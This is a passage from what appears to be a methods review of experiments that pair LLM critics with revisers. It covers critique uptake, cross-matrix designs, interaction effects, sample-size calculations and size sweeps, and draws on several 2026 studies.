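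Counting all these rejections as correct critiques gives the critic too much credit, because a critic can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. In a problem about placing bishops on a chessboard, self-review offered an unexplained formula that gives 42, when the correct answer is 38. A reviser that used this formula would get the wrong answer because of the critic. Tanveer checked whether each rejected answer was wrong but did not grade every explanation, so we can't divide the 23 miscorrections after self-review between the critic and the reviser without reading the critiques.

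The study, which Tanveer calls a controlled pilot, has other limits:

- To stay within a provider's usage limit, Tanveer showed the critics only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they couldn't check the earlier steps of long ones.
- Even so, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable, and Tanveer counted them as acceptances. The critic's true detection rate may be higher than 56%, but its true rate of false rejections may be higher too.
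- Gemini never revised without a critique. Some of the repairs may have come from learning that the answer was wrong, or simply from a second attempt.
- The three critics came from different families. Capability, family and familiarity with Gemini's own reasoning all varied together, so the study can't show which of them mattered.

### Counting a changed answer as a detected error

Tanveer builds on two earlier studies that separate finding an error from fixing it. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) studied models that reviewed their own answers and models that debated in groups of three. In each of the 14 combinations of model, question set and method they analysed, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong.

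The 53% to 94% range shows how often a changed answer is wrong. Tanveer describes it as the failure rate when an error is flagged, but Nilayam and colleagues count any change of answer as a detection. A model that recalculated and made a slip would count as having detected an error, although it had found none. The range therefore doesn't measure how often a reviser fails after a correct critique.

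The range also combines miscorrection with damage. Nilayam and colleagues say that less than 2% of all changes were to correct answers, but their accuracy figures imply a much larger share. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to the science questions in GPQA, it changed 126 of about 580 answers over three runs, and about 43 of the new answers were right. If nearly all the changes had been to wrong answers, accuracy would have risen by about 7 points. It fell by 2, so a large share of the changes must have replaced correct answers with wrong ones, which a separate row for damage would have shown.

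### The same model with different uptake

The other study, *Precise but Uncoupled*, measured uptake directly. It compared two arrangements on 4,181 competition math problems, using gpt-oss-120b in every role. In the pipeline, a planner outlined an approach, an executor wrote the answer, and a reviewer approved it or sent it back. In the group discussion, three peers worked on a shared answer and all had to approve it before submission.

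| | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected answers that were really wrong | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Answer changed after a justified rejection | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Answer fixed after a justified rejection | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answer kept after a false rejection | 92.1% | 70.8% |

The pipeline's reviewer was right more often when it objected, but its objections usually changed nothing. In one case, the reviewer wrote out a corrected answer and the pipeline still submitted the old one. The arrangements used the same underlying model, so the model can't explain why they differed in how often critiques were adopted. They also differed in what each agent saw and who had to approve the answer, among other things. An ignored critique that the outcome table lists as the reviser's failure may therefore result from how the experimenter passes critiques on.

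Requiring the reviser to acknowledge the critique lowered uptake in the pipeline from 33.6% to 17.5% and final accuracy from 85.2% to 82.5%. The reviser could acknowledge the critique without changing its answer. Experimenters should therefore check the revised answer for uptake and disregard the reviser's claims to have made the correction.

Uptake helps explain why a repair failed, but higher uptake does not necessarily make a system better. The pipeline's tendency to keep its answers also protected correct ones from false objections (last row of the table), much as Gemini's did in Tanveer's study. In a smaller test with Gemma 3 27B, the pipeline acted on only 9.2% of justified rejections, compared with 74.2% for the group discussion, but it solved more problems (65.6% against 58.7%).

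### How weak revisers fail

As part of a larger study of model size, *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) graded the content of the critique in each of 50 failures. Neither Tanveer nor *Precise but Uncoupled* did this for every critique. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote and criticised the initial answers, and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model revised them. In all 50 cases, the small model's revision was worse than both the initial answer and the large model's revision from the same critique.

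Human graders scored each critique from 1 (fundamentally wrong) to 5 (completely correct and comprehensive). In 41 cases the critique scored at least 3, meaning it was not misleading. The small reviser tried to apply these critiques but also changed parts of the answer that were already correct. In one logic puzzle, it reassigned items that had been in the right place, while the larger reviser made only the necessary edits. In the other nine cases the critique was misleading, and the small reviser followed it while the larger one kept the original solution.

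Giving the same critique to two revisers helps show whether the critic or the reviser is responsible for damage. The larger model avoided the damage in all 41 cases, so the critiques didn't make it inevitable. This result doesn't prove that the critiques helped, since the larger model might have done as well without them.

The audit can't be used to estimate what share of all failures are the reviser's fault. Yang, Harris and colleagues included only cases where the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the weakest reviser they tested, did worse than the larger reviser. A critique bad enough to mislead both models equally would not have appeared in the sample. An imperfect critique can also score 3, so "not misleading" is a lower standard than "correct".

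Small models can also fail by changing too little. *Feedback That Backfires* tested six models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on issuing commands in a simulated office. The probability of choosing a particular wrong command from four candidates rose from 6% before the model had tried it to 54% after the model had seen it fail. When the models always picked the most probable next word, they produced that exact command in 19% of cases after the failure and never before it. The three SmolLM2 models repeated the command in 27% to 43% of cases, compared with 0% to 3% for the other three models.

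Most of the effect came from having the failed command's text in the prompt. About 83% of the effect remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, so misunderstood error messages were not the main cause. Replacing the command with a short description of the failure removed about three-quarters of the effect. An instruction not to repeat failed commands did not measurably change the probability of repeating them.

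In a test with one 0.5-billion-parameter model and 24 tasks, blocking exact repeats of earlier failed commands reduced them from 31% to 8% of failed commands, but the model still solved 42% of the tasks. Deleting the failed command from the record raised the share of repeats to 80%, because without random sampling the same prompt leads to the same command.

These models were very small and received error messages rather than critiques. But a reviser usually has the initial answer in its prompt, so the same tendency to copy could explain why revisers ignore some critiques. Verma's finding that small coding models often nearly copied their failed programs fits this explanation.

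### Judging whether a reviser acted

For math problems, the usual measure of uptake is whether the final answer changed. This is easy to measure, but a program can count a change of notation as a change of answer, as when Nilayam and colleagues' program treated 12π and 37.7 as different. Such errors are easy to check for by recounting with a program that recognises equivalent answers. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, this recount only moved the pipeline's uptake from 33.6% to 34.0%.

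An answer can change for reasons unrelated to the critique, or stay the same even though the reviser corrected a faulty step. Detecting either case requires comparing the critique with the revised text, which is the only option for essays. Under the guidelines in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), human raters give a single yes-or-no judgement on whether the revision resolved the feedback. The guidelines also describe regression, in which a revision fixes what the user complained about but severely breaks something else. A single yes or no can't record both the fix and the damage, so raters should judge them separately.

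*Seq@K* uses a more detailed procedure with a language model as the rater. The rater sees the feedback, both versions of the answer and a line-by-line comparison of the two, but not the reviser's name or whether either version passed. It judges whether the revision carried out each request and quotes the passage that supports its judgement. All 2,029 of its quotes appear word for word in the revised answers, so none were invented, but the rater could still have misjudged whether a quoted passage meets the request.

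The procedure counts a criterion as broken if the old version met it, the new version doesn't, and none of the requests concerned it. Without the last condition, a clumsy attempt at a requested change would count as damage to an unrelated part of the answer.

Human raters should also grade the critique before they see the revision, because a failed revision can make a reasonable comment look vague in hindsight. They should judge uptake without knowing whether the final answer was correct. At least two people should rate a shared sample, and the experimenter should report how often they agree on each question. The rule for settling disagreements also affects the result. In *LLM-REVal*, an issue counted as improved only if both raters thought so, which gives a lower figure than requiring only one of them to think so.

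Raters will probably agree more easily on what changed than on why. Nilayam and colleagues had two people classify why a model abandoned a correct answer in 50 cases, choosing among self-doubt, a recalculation error, persuasion by another model and other causes. They agreed on 72% of the cases, and most often disagreed about whether the cause was self-doubt or a recalculation error.

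## Pairing many critics with many revisers

Most of the experiments described so far vary one role and hold the other fixed, so they can't show whether a critic that does well with one reviser would also do well with another. An experimenter can test this with a cross-matrix, in which every critic's comments go to every reviser.

### Building the matrix

The experimenter freezes the initial answers, as in a comparison with one reviser, and has each critic comment on all of them. Every reviser then receives the same comments. If the critics wrote new comments for each reviser, one reviser might do better only because it happened to get better comments. The results go in a table with a row for each reviser and a column for each critic. Flawed and correct initial answers again need separate tables.

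The matrix also needs a column without a critique, because each reviser has its own unaided fix rate. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) shows how much this can vary. It measured how much a second model improved on a first model's answers, and how much of that gain came from re-solving the problem. In its main setting, accuracy on GPQA rose by 17.7 points with one pair of models and 54.0 with another. Re-solving accounted for 14.6 points in the first pair and 56.6 in the second, which is more than the total gain because another component was negative. On coding problems, re-solving accounted for less than a third of the gain in both pairs. Without baselines, revisers that are good at solving problems would seem good at using critiques, and the size of this error would depend on the task.

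Critiques and revisions are both partly random, so the experimenter should sample each more than once. When Yu and colleagues prepared training data for their critics, they drew four critiques per answer and five revisions per critique. Reducing these numbers made the trained critics slightly but consistently worse. At that sampling rate, a matrix of five critics and five revisers tested on 300 answers requires 6,000 critiques and 150,000 revisions.

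An experimenter who can't collect many critiques and many revisions has to decide which to reduce. All the revisers work from the same critique, so an unusually good one mostly raises that critic's scores across all of them. A lucky revision raises the score of only one critic-reviser pair, which can make the two models look especially well matched. Extra revisions are therefore more useful for studying how well particular models work together, and extra critiques are more useful for comparing the critics' averages.

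The wording of the revision prompt can also favour one row. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, did much better on exact-length tasks with its own chat format than with plain text. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompt wordings as a sample, like test items, so that averaging over several wordings reduces the error they cause. Choices that stay fixed throughout an experiment, such as temperature or scoring method, don't average out. To measure their effect, the experimenter has to repeat at least part of the matrix with a different choice.

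### Critic effects, reviser effects and interaction

Each cell of the matrix is the sum of four parts:

cell = overall average + reviser effect + critic effect + interaction

The reviser effect is the cell's row average minus the overall average, and the critic effect is its column average minus the overall average. The interaction is what remains of the cell's value after subtracting the overall average and both effects.

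Invented numbers can illustrate the reversal imagined earlier. Critic X, which is terse, finds the flaw 80% of the time, and critic Y, which spells out the repair, finds it 60% of the time. The strong reviser has an *e* of 0.9 with both critics, while the weak one has an *e* of 0.2 with X and 0.5 with Y.

| Reviser | *u* | Fix rate with critic X | Fix rate with critic Y | Better critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
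| Strong | 0.30 | 78% | 66% | X, by 12 points |
| Weak | 0.05 | 17% | 32% | Y, by 15 points |

With the strong reviser, for instance, critic X's fix rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%. The reversal is possible because *e* now depends on the critic as well as the reviser.

The overall average is 48.25%. The strong reviser averages 72% and the weak one 24.5%, so the reviser effects are 23.75 points above and below the overall average. Critic X averages 47.5% and critic Y 49%, so the critic effects are only 0.75 points below and above it. Adding the effects of X and the strong reviser to the overall average gives 48.25 − 0.75 + 23.75, or 71.25%. The pair's actual figure is 78%, and the 6.75-point difference is the interaction.

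Choosing the wrong critic lowers the score by 12 points with the strong reviser and by 15 with the weak one. A report that gave only the critics' averages would suggest that the choice hardly matters.

Subtracting each reviser's unaided fix rate gives critic X net gains of 48 points with the strong reviser and 12 with the weak one, and critic Y net gains of 36 and 27. The subtraction changes the reviser effects. As with a single reviser, it doesn't change the gaps between critics, so it can't create or remove a reversal in their ranking.

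Interactions that only change the size of a critic's lead are harder to interpret, because they depend partly on the scale. In the first section's invented table, critic A led critic B by 3 points with the weak and strong revisers and by 18 with the middling one. A's odds of success were 1.3 times B's with the weak reviser, 1.5 times with the strong one and 2.1 times with the middling one, a much smaller spread. A reversal, however, remains under any change of scale that keeps scores in the same order. An experimenter who finds an interaction should therefore report whether the better critic changes with the reviser or only the size of the lead does.

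### How noise passes for interaction

Chance differences can also produce apparent interactions. Suppose two equally good critics work with two equally good revisers, and each pairing has a fix rate of about 50%, measured on 200 answers. A natural measure of interaction is the first critic's lead with one reviser minus its lead with the other. If the four measured fix rates were independent, this difference would have a standard error of about 7 points, so it would be at least 5 points from zero nearly half the time even with no real interaction.

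Larger matrices don't solve the problem. The critic and reviser effects are averages over many cells, so much of the noise cancels out. The interaction is the variation left over after accounting for those effects, and it contains most of the noise. In a five-by-five matrix with no real differences and the same amount of independent noise in every cell, on average about two-thirds of the variation between cells would appear as interaction.

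To get intervals, the experimenter resamples the initial answers. If there are 300, the computer draws 300 from that list at random, allowing repeats. It recalculates every cell and effect from the drawn answers, then repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for an effect gives its interval. Each drawn answer must keep its results from every cell, because the cells share the same easy and hard items. *Seq@K* resamples this way, keeping all models' results on a task together. If there are several revisions per critique, the experimenter averages their results before resampling.

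The interval should be for the interaction, in points. An interaction's share of the total variation is calculated from squares and can never be negative, so an interval for the share will look like evidence of an interaction even when there is none. A simple extra check is to split the answers at random into two halves and calculate the interactions in each. If critic X really suits the strong reviser, that pair's interaction should be unusually high in both halves.

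A reversal means that critic X is better with one reviser and critic Y is better with the other. Claiming one takes more than a nonzero interaction, because the intervals for both differences must exclude zero.

### A small matrix from *Seq@K*

*Seq@K* reports enough results to try this calculation on real models. In one of its experiments, models had up to five attempts at each of 30 tasks that required reasoning with specialist knowledge. A rubric listed the criteria for each task. After each failed attempt, a critic commented on it, either with access to the rubric (rubric-aware) or without it (rubric-blind). In other runs, the models either made fresh attempts or were told only that they had failed. The repair rate is the share of criteria failed on the first attempt that the model met in its best later attempt.

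| Reviser | Fresh attempts | Bare failure notice | Rubric-blind critic | Rubric-aware critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 37.2% | 36.9% | 26.0% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.1% | 33.9% | 44.0% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8% | 28.5% | 42.0% | 69.8% |

The last two columns form a matrix of two critics and three revisers. The rubric-blind critic averages 37.3% and the rubric-aware critic 73.8%, while the revisers' averages lie between 51.6% and 59.3%. We square each cell's critic effect, reviser effect and interaction, then sum each of the three across cells. Critics account for about 90% of the variation between cells, revisers for 3% and interaction for 7%.

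These shares depend heavily on which critics we include. If we replace the rubric-aware critic with the bare failure notice and keep the same revisers, the critic's share falls to about 10%, the revisers' share rises to 22%, and the interaction's share jumps to 68%. The interaction's typical size barely changes, from 5.2 to 5.4 points per cell. Its share grows because we removed a very large difference between critics. Adding a much weaker reviser would probably raise the revisers' share in the same way. A finding that critics matter more than revisers, or the reverse, therefore applies only to the models and feedback in that matrix.

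The shares of variation are also a poor guide to whether a ranking of critics holds across revisers. Interaction accounts for about 7% of the variation in the invented example too, but there it reverses the ranking, whereas in *Seq@K* the rubric-aware critic was far ahead with every reviser.

Much of the critic effect in *Seq@K* probably comes from only one of the two critics knowing the grading criteria, not from skill at criticism. RefineBench similarly found that just showing a model the whole checklist produced most of the improvement in the first revision.

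The rubric-aware column also combines critiques from two models. Opus 4.7 wrote its own critiques, which gave direct instructions, while DeepSeek and Gemini received probing questions from GPT-5.2. The rubric-blind critic also asked questions, so Opus's unusually large gap of 51.1 points between the two columns may reflect the style of the comments or the change of critic. *Seq@K* also includes Qwen3.6 Max, which received rubric-aware questions from GPT-5.2. For DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, the shares are about 94% for critics, 3% for revisers and 3% for interaction.

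Each condition also began with its own first attempts. If a model happened to fail different criteria in the rubric-blind runs, the critic and reviser had different faults to find and fix. This could explain part of any difference between cells. Reusing the same initial answers in every condition would have prevented it.

With 30 tasks, chance could explain much of the interaction. *Seq@K* made a similar comparison, between a bare notice and fresh attempts, and estimated a difference of −2.1 points with a 95% interval from −11.5 to +5.8, even after pooling five models. Results for single models should be noisier. The average lead of 36.5 points for rubric-aware critics is too large to dismiss as chance, but the differences in that lead between revisers are much less certain.

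The fresh attempts provide a baseline for each reviser. Across the five models, repair rates with rubric-aware critics were 34 to 40 points above this baseline. With rubric-blind critics, they ranged from 11 points below it (Opus) to 11 above (Gemini). This could mean that comments from rubric-blind critics misled Opus and helped Gemini, but two sets of 30 tasks with different first attempts can't establish that.

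### Varying one role at a time

Changing only the critic or only the reviser, as Kim and colleagues did in their WritingBench comparisons, takes less work and addresses the same question. The first table gives the result of each of the five changes of critic, in points on ten-point scales. In each row, the same model revised its own initial answers.

| Reviser | Change of critic | Quality of comments | Adherence to comments | Revision gain |
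|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8B to 32B | +0.165 | −0.169 | +0.060 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B to 32B | +0.132 | −0.223 | +0.094 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8B to 32B | +0.102 | +0.014 | +0.017 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8B to 70B | +0.320 | +0.039 | +0.134 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B to 70B | +0.331 | +0.005 | +0.146 |

The second table gives the results for the four changes of reviser.

| Initial answers | Critiques | Change of reviser | Adherence to comments | Revision gain |
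|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | 4B to 32B | +1.296 | +0.375 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 8B to 32B | +1.001 | +0.314 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.3-70B | 3B to 70B | +1.759 | +0.561 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 8B to 70B | +1.094 | +0.322 |

The Qwen rows of the first table are close to a matrix, since they pair the same two critics with three revisers. The larger critic was slightly ahead with every reviser, and its lead varied by less than 0.08 points.

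The adherence scores vary more. The two smaller Qwen revisers followed the larger critic's comments less closely than the smaller critic's, but Qwen3-32B followed both about equally. We would expect this if the larger critic asked for changes that only a capable reviser could carry out. Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task that called for a love poem of 12 to 16 lines. The larger critic wanted 12 to 14 lines of varying length, concrete sensory images and an emotional arc that followed the seasons. Qwen3-8B used some of the images but wrote 17 lines.

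Other results count against this explanation. The two small Llama revisers showed no such drop, although their larger critic was even bigger. The Qwen revisers also revised their own initial answers, so the comments differed from row to row. Lower adherence did not lead to lower gains, perhaps because following part of an ambitious critique helped about as much as following most of a modest one. Kim and colleagues give no error margins for these comparisons.

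The two tables lack the result needed to measure an interaction between critic and reviser. For the answers written by Qwen3-4B, we know how the small reviser did with each critic's comments, but we know how the large reviser did only with the large critic's comments. If the large reviser had kept its full advantage of 0.375 points with the small critic's comments, the effects of critic and reviser would simply add up. If most of that advantage had disappeared, the larger reviser would have been useful mainly for carrying out difficult critiques. The same combination is missing for the other three sets of answers. Kim and colleagues could have filled each gap with one more run of 1,000 revisions.

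Once an experimenter has found an interaction, the next step is to find out which feature of the comments causes it. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) offers a method in its study of models that revise their translations after an evaluation. A separate model rewrites the evaluation to change its form or level of detail but keeps the score, main issue and recommendation the same. The translator then revises the same initial translation after reading each version.

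In the invented example, this method would mean shortening critic Y's comments until they are as terse as X's. If the weak reviser's fix rate then dropped sharply, the detail must have been helping it. Expanding X's comments to match Y's would be a poor test, because the rewriting model would have to work out the repairs itself, making it a second critic.

### Matrices that cross drafts with revisers

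Some published matrices look like cross-matrices but contain no separate critic. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and models revise. One person or model answered a question and added a sentence or two of explanation. A second saw this answer and could keep or change it. The tasks were rating film reviews from 1 to 10, answering multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, and working out the order of events in a text. Non-expert human annotators and five models took both roles.

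The resulting tables have a row for each reviser and a column for each source of initial answers. Each cell shows the share of revisions that helped minus the share that did harm. Human revisers scored zero or above in nearly every cell, even when the initial answers were better than their own. Models revising film ratings almost always made other models' ratings worse but mostly improved human ratings.

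Tao and colleagues argue that the models were pulling each answer toward the one they would have given themselves, rather than finding errors. This improves answers that were worse than the model's own and harms those that were better. The initial results fit this account, because the average human annotator's ratings were less accurate than any of the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, only DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate model, improved answers from a broad range of sources.

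If this account is right, a mixture of positive and negative cells isn't evidence of interaction. A reviser that ignores the initial answer, solves the problem afresh and is right 80% of the time will lower accuracy by 10 points when 90% of the initial answers are correct, and raise it by 10 when 70% are. A second such reviser that is right 85% of the time will change accuracy by −5 and +15 points, which is 5 points higher in both cells. The effects of the reviser and the initial answers are therefore exactly additive, even though the cells differ in sign. The human row doesn't fit this pattern, because people did not make better answers worse.

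These matrices can't rank critics, but they show why a cross-matrix needs frozen answers and a no-critique column. Without criticism, how a reviser handles an answer depends on which model wrote it. The five models date from 2024 and early 2025. Tao and colleagues also tested two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, but only on revising their own answers, and both became slightly less accurate.

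Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, ran a similar test with two coding models on 116 programming problems. One model wrote a program, then a reviewer read the problem and the program, without running any code, and returned a final program. They instructed the reviewer to leave out explanations, so no critique passed between models. The study therefore crosses writers with reviewers that act as both critic and reviser.

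| Program written by | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by Codex GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that pairing the two models helps in only one direction. Claude's review raised the pass rate of Codex's programs by 18.1 points, while Codex's review lowered the pass rate of Claude's programs by 8.6 points. Both changes were too large to attribute to chance.

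Most of this asymmetry comes from the difference in starting accuracy. Claude was the better reviewer of both sets of programs, by 8.6 points on its own programs and 5.2 points on Codex's. The difference between these leads, which measures the interaction, is 3.4 points, or four problems out of 116, and could easily be due to chance. Averaged over the two reviewers, programs by either writer ended at 87.1%, so after review it hardly mattered who had written the first version. Xiang and colleagues warn that their design can't fully separate the direction of review from the gap in starting accuracy.

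Codex passed 71.6% of the problems alone but 82.8% when it reviewed Claude's programs, so the reviewers weren't simply solving the problems again. Either the first version or the request to check for bugs must have helped. But Codex would have done better by accepting every program unchanged, because it fixed 3 of Claude's failing programs and broke 13 that worked. In one case, it replaced a correct solution based on a sorted list with one that used a different data structure and failed the tests. To find out whether Codex is also a poor critic of Claude's programs, an experimenter would have to collect its comments and give them to a separate reviser.

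### Cheaper designs

The number of critic-reviser pairs grows quickly, so experimenters often test only some of them. Showing a reversal takes at least two critics and two revisers. If one reviser is very weak and the other very strong, the experiment can miss differences between critics that appear only with a reviser of intermediate skill, so a third reviser at that level is worth adding. Without its middling reviser, the first section's table would have shown no interaction and almost no difference between the critics.

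Experimenters can also limit the matrix to one model family, such as a range of Qwen3 or Gemma 3 sizes. This shows how results change with size when training is similar, but it doesn't test revisers with different training. Repeating a comparison once with another model can show that a ranking is unstable, but not why. For example, when *Precise but Uncoupled* reran its test with Gemma 3 27B, the overall ranking of its two arrangements changed, but the difference in uptake remained.

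The least informative shortcut is to have each model revise with its own comments. This fills only the diagonal of the matrix and, like RealCritic, can't separate critiquing skill from revising skill. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* gave several revisers identical answers and feedback, which isolates differences in revising skill but doesn't test the critics.

Another way to save money is to use fewer answers in every cell. Suppose an experiment has three critics, three revisers and 900 answers. The full matrix takes 8,100 revisions. The experimenter can instead divide the answers into three sets of 300 and use one set for each pairing, so that each critic and each reviser works on every set once. This arrangement, called a Latin square, takes 2,700 revisions and compares the critics' averages fairly if there is no interaction. It is a poor test for interaction, since a pairing may do well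 only because its answers were easy. Assigning each answer to a pairing at random makes such imbalances less of a worry. The cells are still noisier than in the full matrix, because each has a third of the answers and the comparisons are no longer paired.

The fix-rate formula can reduce the number of pairings an experimenter needs to run. With five critics and five revisers, the experimenter can estimate *d* for each critic by grading its comments, and *e* and *u* for each reviser by testing it with oracle feedback and with none. The formula predicts the fix rates of all 25 pairings from these 15 estimates. The experimenter then runs only a few pairings where the prediction seems most likely to fail, such as the tersest critic with the weakest reviser. If the measured fix rate is far from the prediction, either *e* depends on the critic or some comments are misleading, and tracing a sample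 of the critiques can show which. A close match is weaker evidence, because the untested pairings could still contain a reversal.

An experimenter who finds a reversal, under any design, should repeat the cells involved on new answers. With five critics and five revisers, there are 100 ways to choose two of each, so the largest reversal in the matrix will usually be partly due to chance.

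## Choosing a reviser and tasks that leave critique differences visible

Even a well-controlled comparison of critics will show no difference between them if a better critique can barely improve the answer with the chosen reviser or tasks. An experimenter can check for this in advance with a short pilot and a sample-size calculation.

### Ceilings and floors

In the first section's example, the strong reviser was at a ceiling and the weak one was at a floor, fixing almost nothing even with a correct critique. In both cases *e* − *u* is small, so good and bad critics get similar scores.

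A high *e* creates a ceiling only if *u* is also high. Claude Opus 4.1 was nearly perfect on RefineBench with checklist feedback but usually failed without it, which leaves plenty of room for critics to differ.

The tasks also affect how much the critics differ in *d*. If a flaw is so obvious that both critics always find it, or so subtle that neither does, no reviser can separate the critics. The most useful flaws are hard to find but easy to fix once pointed out. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* created such flaws by making small changes to good answers. In one example, a database command for deleting inactive accounts loses the condition that limits it to those accounts, so it deletes every account. A reader can easily miss the omission, but restoring the condition takes only a few words.

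The researchers took answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, math and logic, and made four flawed versions of each. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the 2,000 flawed answers with and without feedback. A judge model, given the right correction, decided whether each revision had fixed the flaw, and human annotators mostly agreed with its decisions.

| Feedback | Fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed by Qwen3-8B |
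|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Identifies the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Gives the correction | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The gap between the most and least informative kinds of feedback is 21.3 points with Qwen3-8B but only 5.9 with Gemini, which had already fixed most of the flaws unaided. The researchers tried the two less informative kinds on only 400 answers, so the comparison is not perfectly matched. The paper's text gives lower figures for Qwen3-8B (42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with the correction) than its tables do, but the contrast with Gemini is just as clear.

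A reviser with a moderate unaided fix rate may still respond little to feedback. In an initial test on about 400 of the answers, GPT-OSS-20B fixed 48.5% without feedback, almost the same as Qwen3-8B, but only 54.7% with it. The two models would have seemed equally suitable if only *u* had been measured.

### How many answers an experiment needs

A small difference between critics takes many more answers to detect. If each critic comments on a separate set of flawed answers, the usual approximation is

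answers per critic = 7.85 × [*p*A(1 − *p*A) + *p*B(1 − *p*B)] / (*p*A − *p*B)²

where *p*A and *p*B are the fix rates with the two critics. The constant 7.85 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. The table applies the formula to the three invented revisers from the first section.

| Reviser | Fix rates with critics A and B | Answers per critic, unpaired | Answers shared by both critics, correlation of 0.5 |
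|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 13% and 10% | about 1,770 | about 890 |
| Middling | 68% and 50% | 113 | 57 |
| Strong | 93% and 90% | about 1,350 | about 685 |

Telling the same two critics apart takes 12 to 16 times as many answers with the strong or weak reviser as with the middling one. The critics' fix rates differ by 3 points with both the strong and the weak reviser, but the weak one requires more answers because its fix rates are slightly closer to 50%, where results vary most.

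The last column uses the paired version of the formula, which subtracts a term that grows with the correlation between the two sets of results. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applies this version to comparisons between language models. On 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, pairing reduced the number of questions required by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). The reduction may be larger for two critics who share a reviser, since the same model makes both revisions.

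A common shortcut is to take the number of questions a standard calculator gives for an unpaired comparison and multiply it by one minus the correlation. Kotawala shows that this can give half the correct number. For success rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gave 515 questions instead of 1,028 with three of the five formulas and calculators, because their output allows for the noise in only one of the two groups.

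Randomness in the reviser's output weakens the correlation. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that pairing removes only the variation that comes from questions being easy or hard for both systems. Averaging several revisions reduces the rest. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the variance of a score falls by a third with two samples per question and by half with four. It can't fall by more than two-thirds, so beyond a few samples, adding questions helps more.

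Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to remove randomness, because this can increase the variation between questions. It can also create a ceiling effect that hides differences between critiques. If a reviser would fix a flaw 60% of the time after one critique and 90% of the time after another, always choosing the most probable next word may produce a fix in both cases.

Comparing more critics also takes more answers per critic. Five critics make ten pairs, and the simplest correction tests each pair at 0.5% to keep the overall false-alarm rate at about 5%. The middling reviser would then need 192 answers per critic instead of 113. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends analysing all the systems in one statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty, which extends the paired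 comparison to any number of systems.

### Size sweeps with Qwen3 and Gemma 3

In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues measured how much model size matters in each of three roles by giving two of them to the largest model in a family and varying the size of the model in the third. The Qwen3 models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the Gemma 3 models from 1 to 27 billion.

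The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest scores as the critic or the reviser changed. The last column shows how much the smallest Qwen3 critic added over revision without a critique. The first figure in that column is an average over generators of different sizes, and the second is an average over revisers of different sizes. Scores are percentages except for story sentences, which GPT-4 rated.

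| Task | Gap across Qwen3 critics | Gap across Qwen3 revisers | Gap across Gemma 3 critics | Gap across Gemma 3 revisers | Gain from smallest Qwen3 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | 9.0 | 32.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 | 9.7 and 10.3 |
| Summarising news | 8.0 | 23.4 | 6.3 | 16.8 | 4.6 and 5.2 |
| Logic puzzles | 3.9 | 13.4 | 5.8 | 17.5 | 8.0 and 7.9 |
| Optimising programs | 4.0 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 9.0 and 11.1 |
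| Story sentences | 0.6 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 3.7 and 4.0 |

The reviser mattered more than the critic in all ten comparisons. The contrast was greatest in program optimisation, where a program counts as a success if it runs faster and still works. Scores varied by 4 points across the Qwen3 critics and by 50 points across the revisers.

Chance could explain the whole 4-point gap. On the program test's 500 items, if about half of the programs succeeded and the results for different critics had a correlation of 0.5, the highest and lowest scores among six equally good critics would differ by about 4 points on average. The 50-point gap is far too large for chance, but it reflects how well revisers work unaided and how much they damage, as well as how well they use critiques. With the 32-billion-parameter model in the other two roles, 12 of the 30 combinations of task and reviser size scored below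 the initial answers, and the audit of 50 failures showed that the smallest reviser had spoiled correct parts.

In the main Qwen3 sweep, every critic's comments went to the 32-billion-parameter model, so a reviser ceiling could have hidden differences between critics. Yang, Harris and colleagues repeated the sweeps with the 14-billion and 8-billion-parameter models in the fixed roles, and critic size again mattered least. This makes a ceiling less likely. However, the generator changed along with the reviser, and no sweep sent all the critics' comments to one of the smallest revisers.

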